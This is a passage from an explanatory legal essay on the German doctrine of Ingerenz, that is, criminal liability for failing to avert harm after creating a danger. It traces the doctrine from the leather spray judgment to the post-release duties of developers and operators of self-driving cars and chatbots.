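# Ingerenz and AI developers: criminal liability in Germany for failing to avert harm after release

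## When German criminal law punishes a failure to act

Under the German criminal law doctrine of Ingerenz, someone whose earlier conduct has put others at risk must avert the harm that threatens to follow. If they fail to, a court can convict them of the same offence as a person who caused that harm by acting. The Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch, StGB) does not name Ingerenz. Courts and scholars developed the doctrine, and its statutory basis is section 13, the general rule on committing an offence by omission.

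Most offences in the German Criminal Code describe acts, such as killing or injuring someone. Section 13 extends these offences to people who let the harm happen, but only if they are "legally responsible for ensuring that the result does not occur" (juris' *Criminal Code*, the official English translation) and their omission is equivalent to committing the offence through a positive act.

The Freiburg criminal law professor Roland Hefendehl explains the history behind the word "legally" to his students in *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 1)*. Jurists originally recognised only statute and contract as sources of a duty to act. They later added dangerous prior conduct, and then close personal relationships. From the Nazi period onwards, the courts also accepted moral duties as sufficient, and liability for omissions spread. Parliament introduced section 13 in 1975 to stop this.

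### The elements of the offence

Suppose a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, sees him bleeding on the road and drives home. The pedestrian dies two hours later. The driver may be guilty of negligent killing for causing the collision, an ordinary offence of careless action. Driving away exposes him to a separate and graver charge, manslaughter by omission.

That charge requires a result of the kind the offence describes, here a death, and a rescue step that the driver could physically have taken but did not. The driver could have stopped and called an ambulance. In Hefendehl's example, by contrast, a man out for a walk in Freiburg has not failed to rescue someone who falls into the Rhine at Mannheim, because he is too far away to help.

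The court then has to decide whether the victim would have lived, with a probability bordering on certainty, if the defendant had made the call. This test is known as hypothetical causation (Quasi-Kausalität). In one case from the 1980s, a man beat his wife, saw how badly hurt she was and left her without help. Even an immediate operation would have given her only a small chance of survival, so he could be convicted only of attempt, not of the completed offence.

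The guarantor position (Garantenstellung) limits liability more than any other element. It is the special relationship to a victim or a danger that makes a person answerable for failing to prevent a harm. The duty to act that follows from it is the guarantor duty (Garantenpflicht). The distinction matters when someone makes a mistake. A father who does not realise that the person drowning is his son lacks intent, because he is wrong about the facts that make him a guarantor. If he recognises his son but thinks he owes him nothing because the son has come of age, he is wrong about the law and is excused only if he could not have avoided the error.

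The requirement that an omission be equivalent to active conduct adds little in the driver's case. Manslaughter does not require that death be caused in any particular way, so a guarantor who lets someone die already meets the requirement. Hefendehl explains in *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)* that it matters for offences that must be committed in a particular way. For murder by cruel means, for example, the omission must itself be comparably cruel.

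Manslaughter also requires intent. The driver must have realised that the pedestrian might die without help and have accepted that outcome. He cannot argue in his defence that calling an ambulance would have brought the police and led to his prosecution for the collision. German law recognises that a required act can be too much to ask of someone, but the risk of exposing the offence that created the duty is not a sufficient reason.

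Under section 13(2), the judge may reduce the sentence but does not have to. The reduction is allowed because actively committing a crime is thought to take more criminal energy than letting harm happen. Manslaughter normally carries at least five years in prison, and the reduction lowers that minimum to two.

A bystander who walks past the same pedestrian has only the general duty under Section 323c, which obliges everyone to help in an accident or emergency where help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them. The offence is the failure to help, regardless of what happens to the victim, and the maximum penalty is one year in prison or a fine. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest court for criminal cases, held in BGH (2000) that this duty can cover even someone whom nobody could have saved, unless death is immediate.

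BGH (2023) shows how much the difference matters. In a Hamburg flat that housed several workers, one man was beating another. The defendant, threatened with a beating himself, pushed the victim to the floor and knelt on his back for a photograph. The violence then escalated, and the defendant later left the victim lying naked and unresponsive without calling for help. The trial court sentenced him to ten months for failing to render assistance. The BGH set the conviction aside because the trial court had not considered whether his part in the abuse had made him a guarantor and whether his inaction was an attempted killing.

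### Two kinds of guarantor

Since a 1959 book by Armin Kaufmann, German lawyers have commonly sorted guarantors into two groups. A guarantor for a person (Beschützergarant) must protect particular people or interests against dangers from any source. Spouses have this duty to each other, parents have it to their children, and babysitters and lifeguards take it on with the job. A guarantor for a danger (Überwachergarant) must keep a particular source of danger from harming anyone. Ingerenz falls into this second group, along with the duties of people who control dangerous things or must supervise others.

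One person can have both a duty to protect someone and a duty to stop them from harming others. Parents have both duties toward their child. *Eltern haften für ihre Kinder* (Aumaier and Koch, 2026) reports that the BGH confirmed in October 2025 that the second duty continues after the child is old enough to be criminally responsible. Engaged couples, by contrast, owe each other protection at most and don't have to prevent each other's crimes.

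The driver in the example had no tie to the pedestrian before the collision, so he can only be a guarantor for a danger, and only because of what he did. The classification does not explain why his conduct should be enough to make him one. Hefendehl likewise objects that the whole scheme sorts the duties clearly but gives no reason for any of them, and so cannot be used to decide a doubtful case.

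### Must the earlier conduct have breached a duty?

German courts and most scholars hold that creating a danger makes someone a guarantor, with a legal duty to avert the resulting harm, only if the conduct itself breached a duty. This requirement is called Pflichtwidrigkeit. A speeding driver meets it, but one who keeps to the limit and watches the road does not. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided such a case in 1973. A man driving at a lawful speed struck and badly injured a very drunk pedestrian, and nobody could prove that the driver was at fault. He stopped, ran back, saw no one and drove on, although he thought he had seriously hurt someone. The pedestrian lay unconscious on the road until a lorry ran over him and killed him. The BGH held that the driver was not a guarantor.

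This rests on the idea of permitted risk (erlaubtes Risiko), a risk that the law lets people create because the activity is useful enough. Road traffic is the standard example, since some people will get hurt even if every driver obeys every rule. Someone who stays within the rules breaches no duty, even if harm follows. The BGH still cites its 1973 decision for the principle that socially usual and publicly approved conduct does not normally give rise to Ingerenz. The court applied similar reasoning to an innkeeper who keeps serving a guest despite knowing that the guest is unfit to drive and intends to drive home. The innkeeper becomes a guarantor for the people on the road only if the guest is recognisably no longer responsible for his own actions.

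A breach makes someone a guarantor only if the broken rule exists to protect the interest now in danger. In a textbook example, a householder goes looking for a burglar, falls down the stairs and dies because the burglar runs off instead of helping. The ban on stealing does not exist to prevent falls, so the burglar is not a guarantor for the householder's life. The breach must also create a close danger of the specific harm in question.

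The earlier conduct need not be blameworthy, however. Someone who knocks a person down while too drunk to be criminally responsible must get help if he sobers up beside the victim. In the Hamburg case, the BGH said that an act committed under duress likewise remains wrongful even if the law excuses the person who committed it.

The prevailing view has two main arguments. First, the law would contradict itself if it permitted an act and then attached heightened criminal liability to it. Second, without the requirement, self-defence would lead to odd results. An attacker could make his victim a guarantor by attacking, and a victim who injured him in self-defence and walked away would then face a heavier charge than a passer-by who watched and did the same.

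In BGH (2000), whether the defendant had a guarantor's duty to save a man he had stabbed depended on which stabs caused the death. The man had ambushed the defendant's friend with a knife and then turned on the defendant, who got hold of the knife and stabbed him three times in the thigh, cutting an artery. Once the attacker lay overpowered, the defendant stabbed him at least four more times in the legs and fled. The attacker died. The court held that the first stabs were justified. If they alone caused the death, the defendant was not a guarantor, because the later, unjustified stabs had not increased the danger. He was a guarantor if the later stabs contributed to the death. The trial court's findings supported both possibilities, and the BGH sent the case back. It also left room for an exception where the attacker is not responsible for his actions.

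Georg Freund, Rolf Dietrich Herzberg and Kurt Seelmann have argued for the opposite rule, that any conduct that increases a danger is enough, even if it was permitted. They start from the common intuition that people are responsible for the harm they cause, whether or not they broke a rule, and that everyone must act in a way that injures nobody. A teaching case from FU Berlin's *Unterlassen Fall 2* lends this view some support. A man fends off an attacker, who falls into a pond and cannot swim. The defender, a good swimmer, says he never helps robbers and leaves him to drown. A worksheet from Universität Tübingen (2024) records the minority's argument that an attacker must not lose the law's protection once the attack is over, and the standard reply that causation is neutral and cannot by itself make anyone responsible.

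Much of this debate rests on self-defence cases, but they do not quite settle the case of the careful driver. The drunken pedestrian had attacked nobody, and no one was trying to force a duty on the driver. The remaining objection to the minority view in that case is the argument from contradiction, which is weaker than it looks because permission to drive at the speed limit is not obviously permission to leave an injured man on the road. Under the prevailing view, section 323c has to cover that failure to help, and its maximum sentence is one year in prison.

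The requirement is also less firm in practice than its defenders suggest. In 1986 the BGH ruled on the case of a driver who hit a cyclist at night while doing about 120 km/h where the limit was 100. He looked at the bleeding man and drove home, and the cyclist bled to death. The cyclist might have swerved at the last moment, and the driver could not have avoided the collision at 100 km/h either, so he was not guilty of negligent killing. The BGH nevertheless treated him as a guarantor and found attempted manslaughter by omission. The court considered it enough that the speeding was directly connected with the accident, because it was now deciding whether he had to act and no longer whether the collision was his fault.

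Most scholars reject this. Hefendehl objects that if the breach made no difference to the accident, the court has in substance given up the requirement and is holding a man liable by chance, because he happened to be doing something forbidden. The objection is hard to answer when the case is compared with the 1973 decision, because neither driver's collision could be attributed to a breach of duty, yet only the speeding driver was held liable as a guarantor.

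### The case against Ingerenz altogether

A small group of scholars would abolish Ingerenz. Ernst-Joachim Lampe argued against it in 1960 and Bernd Schünemann in 1974. One objection is that it violates Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, which requires that people be able to foresee what is punishable. Critics argue that they cannot if an unspecified earlier act can create a general duty to intervene.

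Schünemann's own objection is that a person who merely created a danger in the past no longer controls it. Someone who commits a crime by acting controls what happens, so he argues that an omission can be treated as equal only if the person has comparable control over the cause of the harm, as a dog owner has over the dog. The person who created the danger could still step in, but so could anyone else nearby.

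Defenders reply that the courts have developed criteria precise enough for people to foresee their liability, and that control does not always end with the act. For example, an owner who lets a dog off the lead and watches it attack a passer-by can still call it back. They answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that it would be strange for the law to forbid people to create a danger but let them stand by once they had created it. The dog example answers only part of Schünemann's objection, because control does not continue in every case. The consistency argument applies more widely because it does not depend on control.

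Mittelberg's Düsseldorf dissertation, *Die Ingerenz* (2025), finds that scholars still dispute whether the doctrine should exist, and that its supporters argue even more about its requirements, above all the legal quality of the prior conduct. Those who require a breach of duty do not always mean the same thing by it. Some require only carelessness, while others also require that the carelessness caused the danger. Scholars disagree with the court's 1986 decision on this second requirement.

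Mittelberg agrees with the prevailing view but justifies it differently. He derives Ingerenz from the principle, which he finds throughout German law, that whoever unlawfully interferes with another's rights must remove the consequences. The best-known expression of this principle is section 1004 of the Civil Code, which lets owners demand that an interference with their property cease. The prior conduct must therefore have been objectively unlawful. He allows exceptions, such as when someone lawfully sacrifices an uninvolved person's interests to avert a greater danger and then has to deal with the results.

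Most of Mittelberg's colleagues judge unlawfulness by what a careful observer could have recognised at the time of the act. He wants a purely objective test, under which conduct can be unlawful even if the danger was not recognisable at that time.

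## Releasing a product as prior dangerous conduct

A company that has sold a dangerous product is much like the driver who has hit a pedestrian. Its managers created the danger, and by the time they learn how serious it is, they no longer control the product. Other guarantors for a danger have a present connection to it, as a dog owner has to the dog. Ingerenz is based on the earlier act, so it can still apply to the managers after the sale. It also places the duty on the right people, because anyone may learn that a product injures its users, but only the seller put it on the market, and did so for profit.

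The leading case is the Bundesgerichtshof's *Lederspray-Urteil* (leather spray judgment) of 6 July 1990 (BGHSt 37, 106). Scholars who write about AI and criminal law still base arguments on it.

### The leather spray case

A German company made sprays for waterproofing, dyeing and caring for leather, and sold them through two subsidiaries. From late autumn 1980 it received reports that users had fallen ill, mostly with breathing trouble, coughs, nausea, chills and fever. Doctors regularly found fluid in the patients' lungs, and some patients went into intensive care.

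The company looked for the cause and found no manufacturing fault. One spray had contained more silicone oil since mid-1980, so the company reversed that change in early 1981. The reports kept coming, so it removed the silicone oil altogether and, from March 1981, went back to an earlier supplier of another ingredient. That did not help either, and users of a second brand began to fall ill. In mid-April the company stopped making and selling some of the sprays, then resumed after a few days because its own chemists had found nothing.

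On 12 May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting solely to discuss the injuries. The chief chemist told them that nothing so far pointed to a toxic effect and there was no reason for a recall. He suggested hiring an outside institute to run tests and improving the warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a sales stop, a recall or a warning campaign only if the tests revealed a "real product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of the two subsidiaries adopted the decision for their own brands. More users fell ill, and the company began a recall only in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened. At the time of the judgment, nobody had yet identified the harmful substance.

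The regional court in Mainz convicted the managers over a total of 42 injuries. In ten of these cases, the company had made or sold the spray after the May meeting. The Bundesgerichtshof treated these as ordinary offences committed by acting, because the managers had continued to sell the spray. In the other 32, the can had reached the shops but not the customer when the managers should have reacted, so they were liable only for an omission, the failure to recall it. The 28 omissions after the meeting counted as dangerous bodily harm, an intentional offence, and the four before it as negligent bodily harm. Kirsch (2010) notes in *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht* that the same offences are now in sections 224 and 229 of the Criminal Code.

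Two directors of the parent company received suspended prison sentences of eighteen months, and the head of one subsidiary received one of a year. All three were also fined for the negligent injuries. The head of the other subsidiary was only fined. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld these sentences but acquitted the chief chemist, whom the trial court had convicted of aiding the others.

The 32 omissions are the important part of the case because they concern cans that the managers may have had no reason to suspect were harmful when they shipped them. Without a guarantor position, no court could have punished the managers for failing to recall those cans.

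### How the court found a breach of duty

The trial court had relied on the civil-law product monitoring duty (Produktbeobachtungspflicht), which requires a manufacturer to monitor a product after sale and respond to dangers. The Bundesgerichtshof saw some merit in this but left open whether duties designed to secure compensation can also support a criminal conviction, because it considered the managers guarantors through Ingerenz anyway.

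Ingerenz required earlier conduct in breach of a duty. That conduct was the release of the sprays onto the market (Inverkehrbringen), and the court gave two reasons why it was a breach. The first, which is very broad, is that the law in principle forbids anyone to create a danger that will injure others if nobody steps in. The court derived this from the general protection of bodily integrity and held that it applies even where no specific rule penalises the conduct. The second is that a consumer goods statute of the time banned the sale of everyday articles whose composition could damage health in normal use. Because the ban existed to protect health, it also met the requirement that the broken rule protect the interest now in danger.

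One defendant objected that the sales could not be considered careless before the May meeting at the earliest. The court replied that carelessness was not necessary, because it is enough that the law disapproves of the dangerous result. The managers also could not rely on permitted risk. The law may tolerate the occasional faulty item that mass production turns out even when the product is sound, but the number of injuries showed that these cans were not isolated failures.

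The court did not think this was too harsh, because being a guarantor is not in itself a crime. A guarantor has a duty to act and becomes liable only by culpably failing to do so. A manager who shipped a can in good faith and recalled it in time would have been a guarantor but would have committed no offence.

Schünemann, who wants to abolish Ingerenz, had rejected any criminal duty to recall goods that have left the company. He argued that Ingerenz leads to absurd results because a retired manager would remain a guarantor, while a new manager who had released nothing would not be one. The court answered that a new manager takes over the guarantor position with the job, and that a retired manager need only do what is still possible from outside the company. It also denied that a manufacturer is in the same position as any third party once the goods are sold. Injury reports collect at the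 manufacturer, and dealers and customers are more likely to act on a recall from the company that knows the product.

### A breach inferred from the danger

The main criticism is that the court inferred the breach of duty from the dangerous outcome. Under the court's first reason, anyone who endangers life or limb thereby breaches a duty, so requiring a breach excludes almost nobody. The careful driver in the 1973 case would also be a guarantor, although the court declined to treat him as one.

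The court understated this step by appealing to the settled rule that the earlier conduct need not be blameworthy. That rule concerns people like the drunk, whose careless conduct the law merely excuses, but a manager who ships a spray that any careful manufacturer would have shipped has breached no standard of behaviour. The court itself named Schünemann, and probably Günther Jakobs, as requiring carelessness here. Mittelberg's purely objective test would support the court, but it faces the same objection.

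The court's treatment of permitted risk has a similar weakness, because the managers learned the number of injuries only after the release. Münster (2022), in *Bestrafte Innovation?*, a book on the release of autonomous machines, warns that courts in product cases tend to treat what is easy to grasp in hindsight as if it had been easy to grasp before. He thinks this danger is particularly great with new technology, because there is no comparable product to measure the decision against.

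The statutory ban is the better of the court's two reasons because it prohibited the sale itself, regardless of what the seller knew. But it applied to articles that do harm through their material composition, which software doesn't have. A prosecutor in an AI case would need another rule that prohibits the release.

Helmut Frister, Friedrich Dencker and, in his early work, Lothar Kuhlen reach the court's result more directly, by holding that a risky release is enough to make the manufacturer a guarantor, even if it breached no duty. This is the minority view of Ingerenz, applied to products. The best argument for it, which also applies to driving, is that the law can permit a useful risk on condition that whoever takes it deals with the consequences. But the view is hard to limit. Since driving is risky too, its supporters must explain why a careful manufacturer becomes a guarantor and a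 careful driver does not, or accept that both do.

### The same defect after a careless and a careful release

*Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für «smarte» Produkte* (Gless and Wohlers 2019), an article mainly on Swiss law, gives an example that shows where these views differ. Engineers train a lane-keeping assistant to recognise the orange-yellow lines that mark roadworks. The assistant does well in validation, on the test course and in trial drives. After it goes on the market, accidents near roadworks accumulate. In direct sunlight the sensor mistakes patches of resurfaced asphalt for road markings, and the car follows them.

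In a first variation of the example, the manufacturer skipped the trial drives to meet a launch date. Its managers read the accident reports and do nothing, and another car swerves and injures a pedestrian. Strict Ingerenz covers this case because releasing the system after inadequate tests was careless, the duty to test exists to protect people on the road, and testing is supposed to prevent this kind of injury. A prosecutor could already charge the managers with negligent bodily harm for the release. Their guarantor position adds a charge for the later inaction, when they know about the danger. If they accept that more people will get hurt, that offence is intentional, as it was for the leather spray managers after their meeting.

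Had the manufacturer carried out the trial drives, they might have taken place under cloud and revealed nothing. Its carelessness would then have made no difference, and the case would resemble that of the speeding driver in 1986. The manufacturer would still be a guarantor on the court's reasoning in that case, but not on the view of the many scholars who reject the decision.

If the manufacturer in Gless and Wohlers's own version of the example ran every test a careful developer would have run, and nobody could have foreseen the effect of sunlight on resurfaced asphalt, then the release breached no duty of care. Under strict Ingerenz, the managers are therefore not guarantors and owe at most what a bystander owes under section 323c. This is so even though they again read the reports and do nothing, they know as much as in the first version, and the pedestrian suffers the same injury.

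Under the leather spray court's reasoning, the developers would be guarantors, because the danger itself is legally disapproved regardless of what they could have known. They would also be guarantors under the view that a risky release is enough, and that view fits a learning system better than it fits the spray. The leather spray company had sold the same products for a long time without such complaints, so calling those sales risky also relies on some hindsight. But the maker of a system that nobody can fully predict knows at release that it will sometimes go wrong, even without knowing how.

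### Is it careless to release an unpredictable system?

That knowledge can also count against the manufacturer. If a learning system is certain to go wrong sometimes, releasing one may be careless in itself. Strict Ingerenz would then cover the second version as well, and the managers could be charged with negligence from the first injury onwards.

*Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (Gleß and Weigend 2014) begins with foreseeability, which negligence requires. If a self-driving car misreads a dirty give-way sign and injures a cyclist, the manufacturer may say that it could not have foreseen this because the car interprets its data independently. Gleß and Weigend compare this defence to that of a zoo director who lets a tiger out and, when it bites a passer-by, points to the unpredictable nature of wild animals. They argue that anyone who releases something without being able to control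 it reliably has to expect harm of every kind, so foreseeability is no real obstacle to a conviction.

A person who can foresee an injury and goes ahead is usually negligent. If that rule applied to AI, nobody could release such systems. Gleß and Weigend therefore lower the standard of care by weighing benefit against risk. Because society benefits from the technology, they think it would be unfair to use criminal law to place all of the unavoidable risk on those who make and run it. A self-driving car that in rare cases stops suddenly in an unplanned situation may go on sale after sufficient tests, because such cars promise large benefits. Toys and combat drones must meet stricter standards, because Gleß and Weigend see less social value in them.

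Whether a release is careless depends mostly on weighing its benefit to the public against the foreseeable harm. Releasing a tiger has no public benefit, so it is careless as soon as harm is foreseeable. The tiger comparison shows that unpredictability is no excuse, but it does not settle whether someone may release something unpredictable that is also useful.

Münster argues that technical progress could stall if every accident brought a risk of prosecution. But without criminal liability, he says, victims could only claim money, and a company can factor those payments into its decision to sell. His book deals with negligence in the release of machines that act physically on their surroundings, so it does not cover chatbots.

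Gless and Wohlers call the problem "foreseeable unforeseeability". Smart products adapt in use and exchange data with other products, which makes them valuable but also means nobody can predict exactly how they will react. Their article, like the 2014 one, rejects a general exemption for manufacturers, which would shift the risk of innovation onto consumers and passers-by. It also rejects the opposite view, that manufacturers must answer for every harm, because that would in effect introduce liability without fault into criminal law.

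They set more concrete limits than a general weighing would. They argue that cars that keep learning individually should not be on public roads, and that the manufacturer should instead evaluate driving data centrally and send out updates. In their view, releasing a state-approved product is careless only if the manufacturer had safety information that the authorities lacked. But they admit that there are no settled standards for how much training data a system needs or what error rate is low enough. Even the case of the skipped trial drives is therefore harder to prosecute than it looks, because the prosecutor has to show what testing would have been adequate.

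Schäfer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence und Strafrecht*, proposes such a standard for deep neural networks, the layered programs that learn patterns from data. According to the review *Milan Schäfer* (Schiemann, 2025), he regards a release as careless if another law forbids it, as one did for fully autonomous cars when he wrote. Otherwise, whether a release is careless depends mainly on the error rate. In extensive and suitable tests, the system must make fewer errors than a human, or exceptionally the same number, and no more than any other technology that also beats humans. The developer must also have taken every reasonable step to reduce the risk. If a qualified person could sensibly check each decision and this would make the system safer, releasing it without such checks is careless. Schäfer does not go further because a general ban would keep out systems that do a task better than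 people, and so would fail to protect the lives it was meant to protect.

This is easier to apply than a weighing of social benefits, but a count of errors may not show how the errors differ in kind. Gless and Wohlers point out that smart cars may have quite different accidents from human drivers, and argue that in that case the standard should fit the system rather than the human driver. The lane-keeping assistant might cause fewer accidents overall and still swerve where any driver would have gone straight on.

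Schäfer also holds that a manufacturer can act with intent without foreseeing who will be injured or how the network will reach the harmful decision. Schiemann doubts this and asks whether, if the system is uncontrollable anyway, such cases would too often be treated as intentional crimes when negligence describes the wrong much better.

Gleß and Weigend, Gless and Wohlers, and Schäfer largely agree that a company may release an unpredictable system if it has taken enough care. The more generously the law permits such releases, the fewer developers become guarantors under strict Ingerenz, yet all of them want the manufacturer to keep monitoring the system. Schäfer discusses the legal basis of monitoring and recall separately from whether the release was careless. This is necessary because a manufacturer whose system passes his test has breached no duty of care by releasing it, and so cannot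 be a guarantor on that ground.

Gless and Wohlers argue that a manufacturer remains responsible for a product it was allowed to sell, because it alone has the necessary information and consumers rely on it to react. They are replying to critics who say that criminal law can attach a duty only to a danger that someone created carelessly, and that there is no such danger if the defect comes to light only after release. Gless and Wohlers would exempt the manufacturer only for a short time, while the first signs of a defect are still too weak to call for an update or a recall. Gleß and Weigend speak of a "sleeping Ingerenz", but they classify the duty as one to secure a source of danger (Verkehrssicherungspflicht), which arises from lawfully taking a heightened risk and needs no earlier breach.

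## Other grounds for the duty: control of a danger and the user's reliance

Someone who lawfully digs a trench in a road still has to fence it off. If this duty to secure a source of danger also covers products after sale, a court can treat an AI manufacturer as a guarantor without finding fault in the release.

### Sleeping Ingerenz

In *Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, an article on Swiss law, Gless (2013) uses the term "sleeping Ingerenz" for a guarantor position that begins when a product goes on the market but at first requires very little. A company that keeps to the current state of science and technology may sell a new product, but must then monitor it. It must do more only once it recognises, or should recognise, that the product is dangerous. Her main example is thalidomide, a sedative that its maker advertised to pregnant women and that caused severe malformations in their children.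 She argues that the maker of such a drug would today have to watch for harm to embryos in particular and recall the drug if it suspected any.

Gleß and Weigend apply this idea to AI. Anyone who introduces or uses a system that nobody can fully control exposes the public to a heightened risk, partly for their own profit. They must therefore keep monitoring the system and act on the dangers they discover. If a self-driving car turns out to behave dangerously in more than a few rare situations, and not only when someone grossly misuses it, the manufacturer must stop selling it and may have to recall it.

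Unlike Ingerenz in the strict sense, this duty needs no earlier breach, so the managers who tested the lane-keeping assistant properly and later ignored the accident reports would be guarantors. This comes close to the minority view of Ingerenz and raises the same question about the careful driver, who also takes a lawful risk. A possible answer is Gless's point that the manufacturer creates a higher risk than everyday life unavoidably involves, which ordinary driving arguably does not. But this answer gets weaker as a technology spreads, because a duty based on an exceptional risk should shrink as the risk becomes normal. Gleß and Weigend expect that driverless cars will one day be a normal risk of traffic, and that their operators will then be liable only for avoidable design and programming errors. They are discussing which injuries the law should attribute to an operator, however, not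 who is a guarantor.

Gless also infers a guarantor duty from the Swiss Product Safety Act, which requires manufacturers to take reasonable measures to detect and avert dangers for as long as people can be expected to use the product. In an earlier case about a garage door, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that a manufacturer who knew of defects in other products had no guarantor duty to inform customers, because keeping silent was not as serious as actively causing harm. Gless considers that reasoning outdated now that statutes regulate monitoring and recalls. She still wants courts to define the resulting duties narrowly, so that the manufacturer does not bear the whole risk of innovation.

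In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, a book on criminal responsibility for AI products, Ibold (2024) rejects inferring a manufacturer's guarantor duty from its statutory duties. German product safety law contains extensive monitoring duties and, in some circumstances, a duty to recall. But a legal duty to act does not show that someone who breaches it should be punished for the harm as if they had caused it. Section 323c, for example, requires passers-by to help in an emergency but does not make them guarantors. Ibold therefore looks for a reason why the manufacturer in particular should have to prevent the harm.

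### When the product leaves the manufacturer

A person who has dug a trench can still fence it, but a manufacturer no longer has a product within reach once someone has bought it. For this reason, Schünemann argued in 1979 that a manufacturer stops being a guarantor for a danger when the product leaves its control. According to Ibold, he has since given up this view and now regards the manufacturer as a guarantor for the people who use the product.

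Another scholar, Brammsen, keeps the idea of control but extends it beyond physical possession. He argues that manufacturers remain guarantors after the sale because people have settled expectations of them. It is doubtful that this is still control, because expecting a company to deal with a danger does not give the company power over it. The argument therefore depends on trust.

Claus Roxin bases the duty directly on trust. A buyer usually cannot check whether a product is safe and has to rely on the manufacturer to observe all the safety standards. Roxin concludes that the manufacturer is a guarantor for a person, like a lifeguard or babysitter. On this view it does not matter that the product has left the factory, because customers most need to trust the product when they are using it. Schünemann now takes a similar view, but he thinks such trust is justified only for branded goods.

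The theory suits AI well where users are concerned. Ibold points out that even inside a company, only the technical experts understand how a product works, and their colleagues have to trust their explanations. Customers know even less than those colleagues.

The reliance theory works much less well for bystanders. The pedestrian whom the lane-keeping assistant injures did not choose the car, may never have heard of its manufacturer and relied on nothing it promised. Pedestrians may rely on the cars around them being safe, but they also rely on drivers to keep to the rules, and that does not make each driver a guarantor for the life of every pedestrian. A recall made for the driver's sake would also have saved the pedestrian, but this does little to help the theory, because the charge concerns the pedestrian's injury and the manufacturer must therefore have owed its duty to the pedestrian.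 The theory can thus explain the leather spray convictions, where sprays sold for consumer use injured people, more easily than a case about a self-driving car.

Lothar Kuhlen once thought a risky release was enough to make the manufacturer a guarantor. He now bases the guarantor position on several grounds together and does not say which kind of guarantor the manufacturer is. His approach avoids the weakness of any single ground but leaves open whether bystanders are protected.

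### Ibold's combined account

Ibold first questions whether the difference between acts and omissions matters in product cases. In a technical system, she argues, one can replace a duty to act with a duty to refrain, or the reverse, without changing how the system affects outsiders. When a robot takes over a factory worker's task, for example, the worker's new job may be to step in if something goes wrong, so a mistake that used to be an act is now an omission. Machine learning has a similar effect on programming. A programmer who writes a faulty rule has acted, whereas a developer who fails to test a rule the system learned has failed to act, but the result for the injured person is the same.

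She adds that the law requires the same care in both cases. Even Joachim Vogel, who denies that duties of care and guarantor duties always match, accepts that they do when the guarantor position comes from a duty to secure a source of danger.

This argument is more convincing before release than after it. If a developer skips a test and then releases the system, a prosecutor can charge the release as an act. But a manager who learns of a defect after the last sale may have done nothing since then that a court could call an act. In that case, section 13 still requires a guarantor position. Ibold addresses this by asking why a manufacturer owes any duty at all, and she treats the answer as valid for both acts and omissions.

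Ibold starts with the risk that the manufacturer has created. She argues that the constitution protects the manufacturer's freedom to do business and to innovate, and that in return the manufacturer is responsible for preventing the resulting harm. The regional court in Aachen reasoned similarly in the thalidomide case that, because every medicine has some unwanted side effects, a manufacturer that sells one creates a source of danger and must prevent harm from it. Ibold argues that this responsibility cannot end at release, because that is when the manufacturer starts to earn money from the product.

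In her view, the responsibility is greater because the people affected cannot understand the product well enough to protect themselves. The manufacturer is better placed to act, as the court in the leather spray case had already argued, and it has the distribution channels needed for a recall. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm with the least effort the "cheapest cost avoider".

Being able to prevent harm easily does not by itself make someone a guarantor. The strong swimmer beside the pond could easily have saved the drowning robber, but under the prevailing view he was not a guarantor. This ability can only help to decide who should act among people who already have some connection to the danger. The point about understanding is more useful because it covers bystanders better than Roxin's theory does. A pedestrian cannot protect herself against a hidden software fault, whether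 or not she trusted the manufacturer.

Ibold's main point about AI is that its producers often have more influence over their products after release than makers of ordinary goods do. The leather spray company could only ask shops and customers to return the cans or stop using them. AI systems regularly keep automatic logs, so the producer can keep learning about their risks. With an update, the producer can remove a bug, add a new capability, unlock one that was there from the start or transfer what one system has learned to another. It can also send a warning directly to the product, which displays it to the user.

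If Ibold is right, Schünemann's old objection no longer applies to many AI products, because the producer keeps some control over them. Ibold admits that producers know less about the risks of systems that continue learning in use, and of foundation models, which can serve many different purposes. But she thinks producers still have some control, because they chose the training data and the learning method, the system's behaviour is not completely unpredictable, and the logs can fill some of the gaps in their knowledge.

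However, a developer can leave out logs and updates, and a company should not be able to escape its duty by releasing a dangerous system that it cannot monitor or update. Ibold could reply that the company still created the risk, and a prosecutor might argue that releasing such a system without any means of correcting it was careless. But the company would lack the control that distinguishes AI from leather spray.

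### Developers and operators in three forms of release

A developer builds an AI system and determines how it behaves, while an operator runs it and decides where and for whom. One company may do both, but the two roles allow different measures against a danger. Gleß and Weigend use the word *Betreiber* both for those who introduce a system and for those who use it, so the duty they describe can cover developers and operators. Much of the German debate is about cars, so applying its arguments to chatbots and downloadable models requires inference.

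#### A vehicle with remote updates

A manufacturer that can update its cars remotely fits Ibold's account best. If the lane-keeping assistant fails near roadworks, the manufacturer can compare accidents across all its cars, send out corrected software and, until that is ready, warn drivers not to use the assistant there. It would be a guarantor because it created the risk and because it still has some control over the danger. The reliance theory would add a duty towards the buyer and probably the passengers, but not clearly towards a pedestrian.

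A taxi company that operates a driverless fleet controls its cars in a more traditional sense, as an owner controls a dog. It can take the cars off the road, so it would be a guarantor even if the duty required physical control. But it usually cannot rewrite the software, so its duty would be to install updates, pass on accident reports and stop using cars it knows to be dangerous.

Gless and Wohlers argue that the private driver of a highly automated car is responsible only for their own conduct, such as handing control to the system when they should not have or failing to take it back in time. If someone uses a connected car properly and it still causes an accident, Gless and Wohlers expect prosecutors to look mainly at the manufacturer, but also at whoever provides the network connection or the road infrastructure. The involvement of these other providers could complicate the manufacturer's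 duty. If the car swerved because a roadside transmitter sent it false data, the manufacturer might be able to make the car ignore the signal, but only the transmitter's operator could correct the data.

#### A chatbot on the company's servers

A chatbot's lack of physical form does not prevent liability. According to Schiemann, Schäfer applies the principles of criminal producer liability, including the duty to monitor a product after its release, to any AI system placed on the market, whether physical or not.

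A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers stays under the developer's control. The developer can change the model for all users at once or switch it off, so even on Schünemann's 1979 view, the developer would have a duty to keep the chatbot from causing harm.

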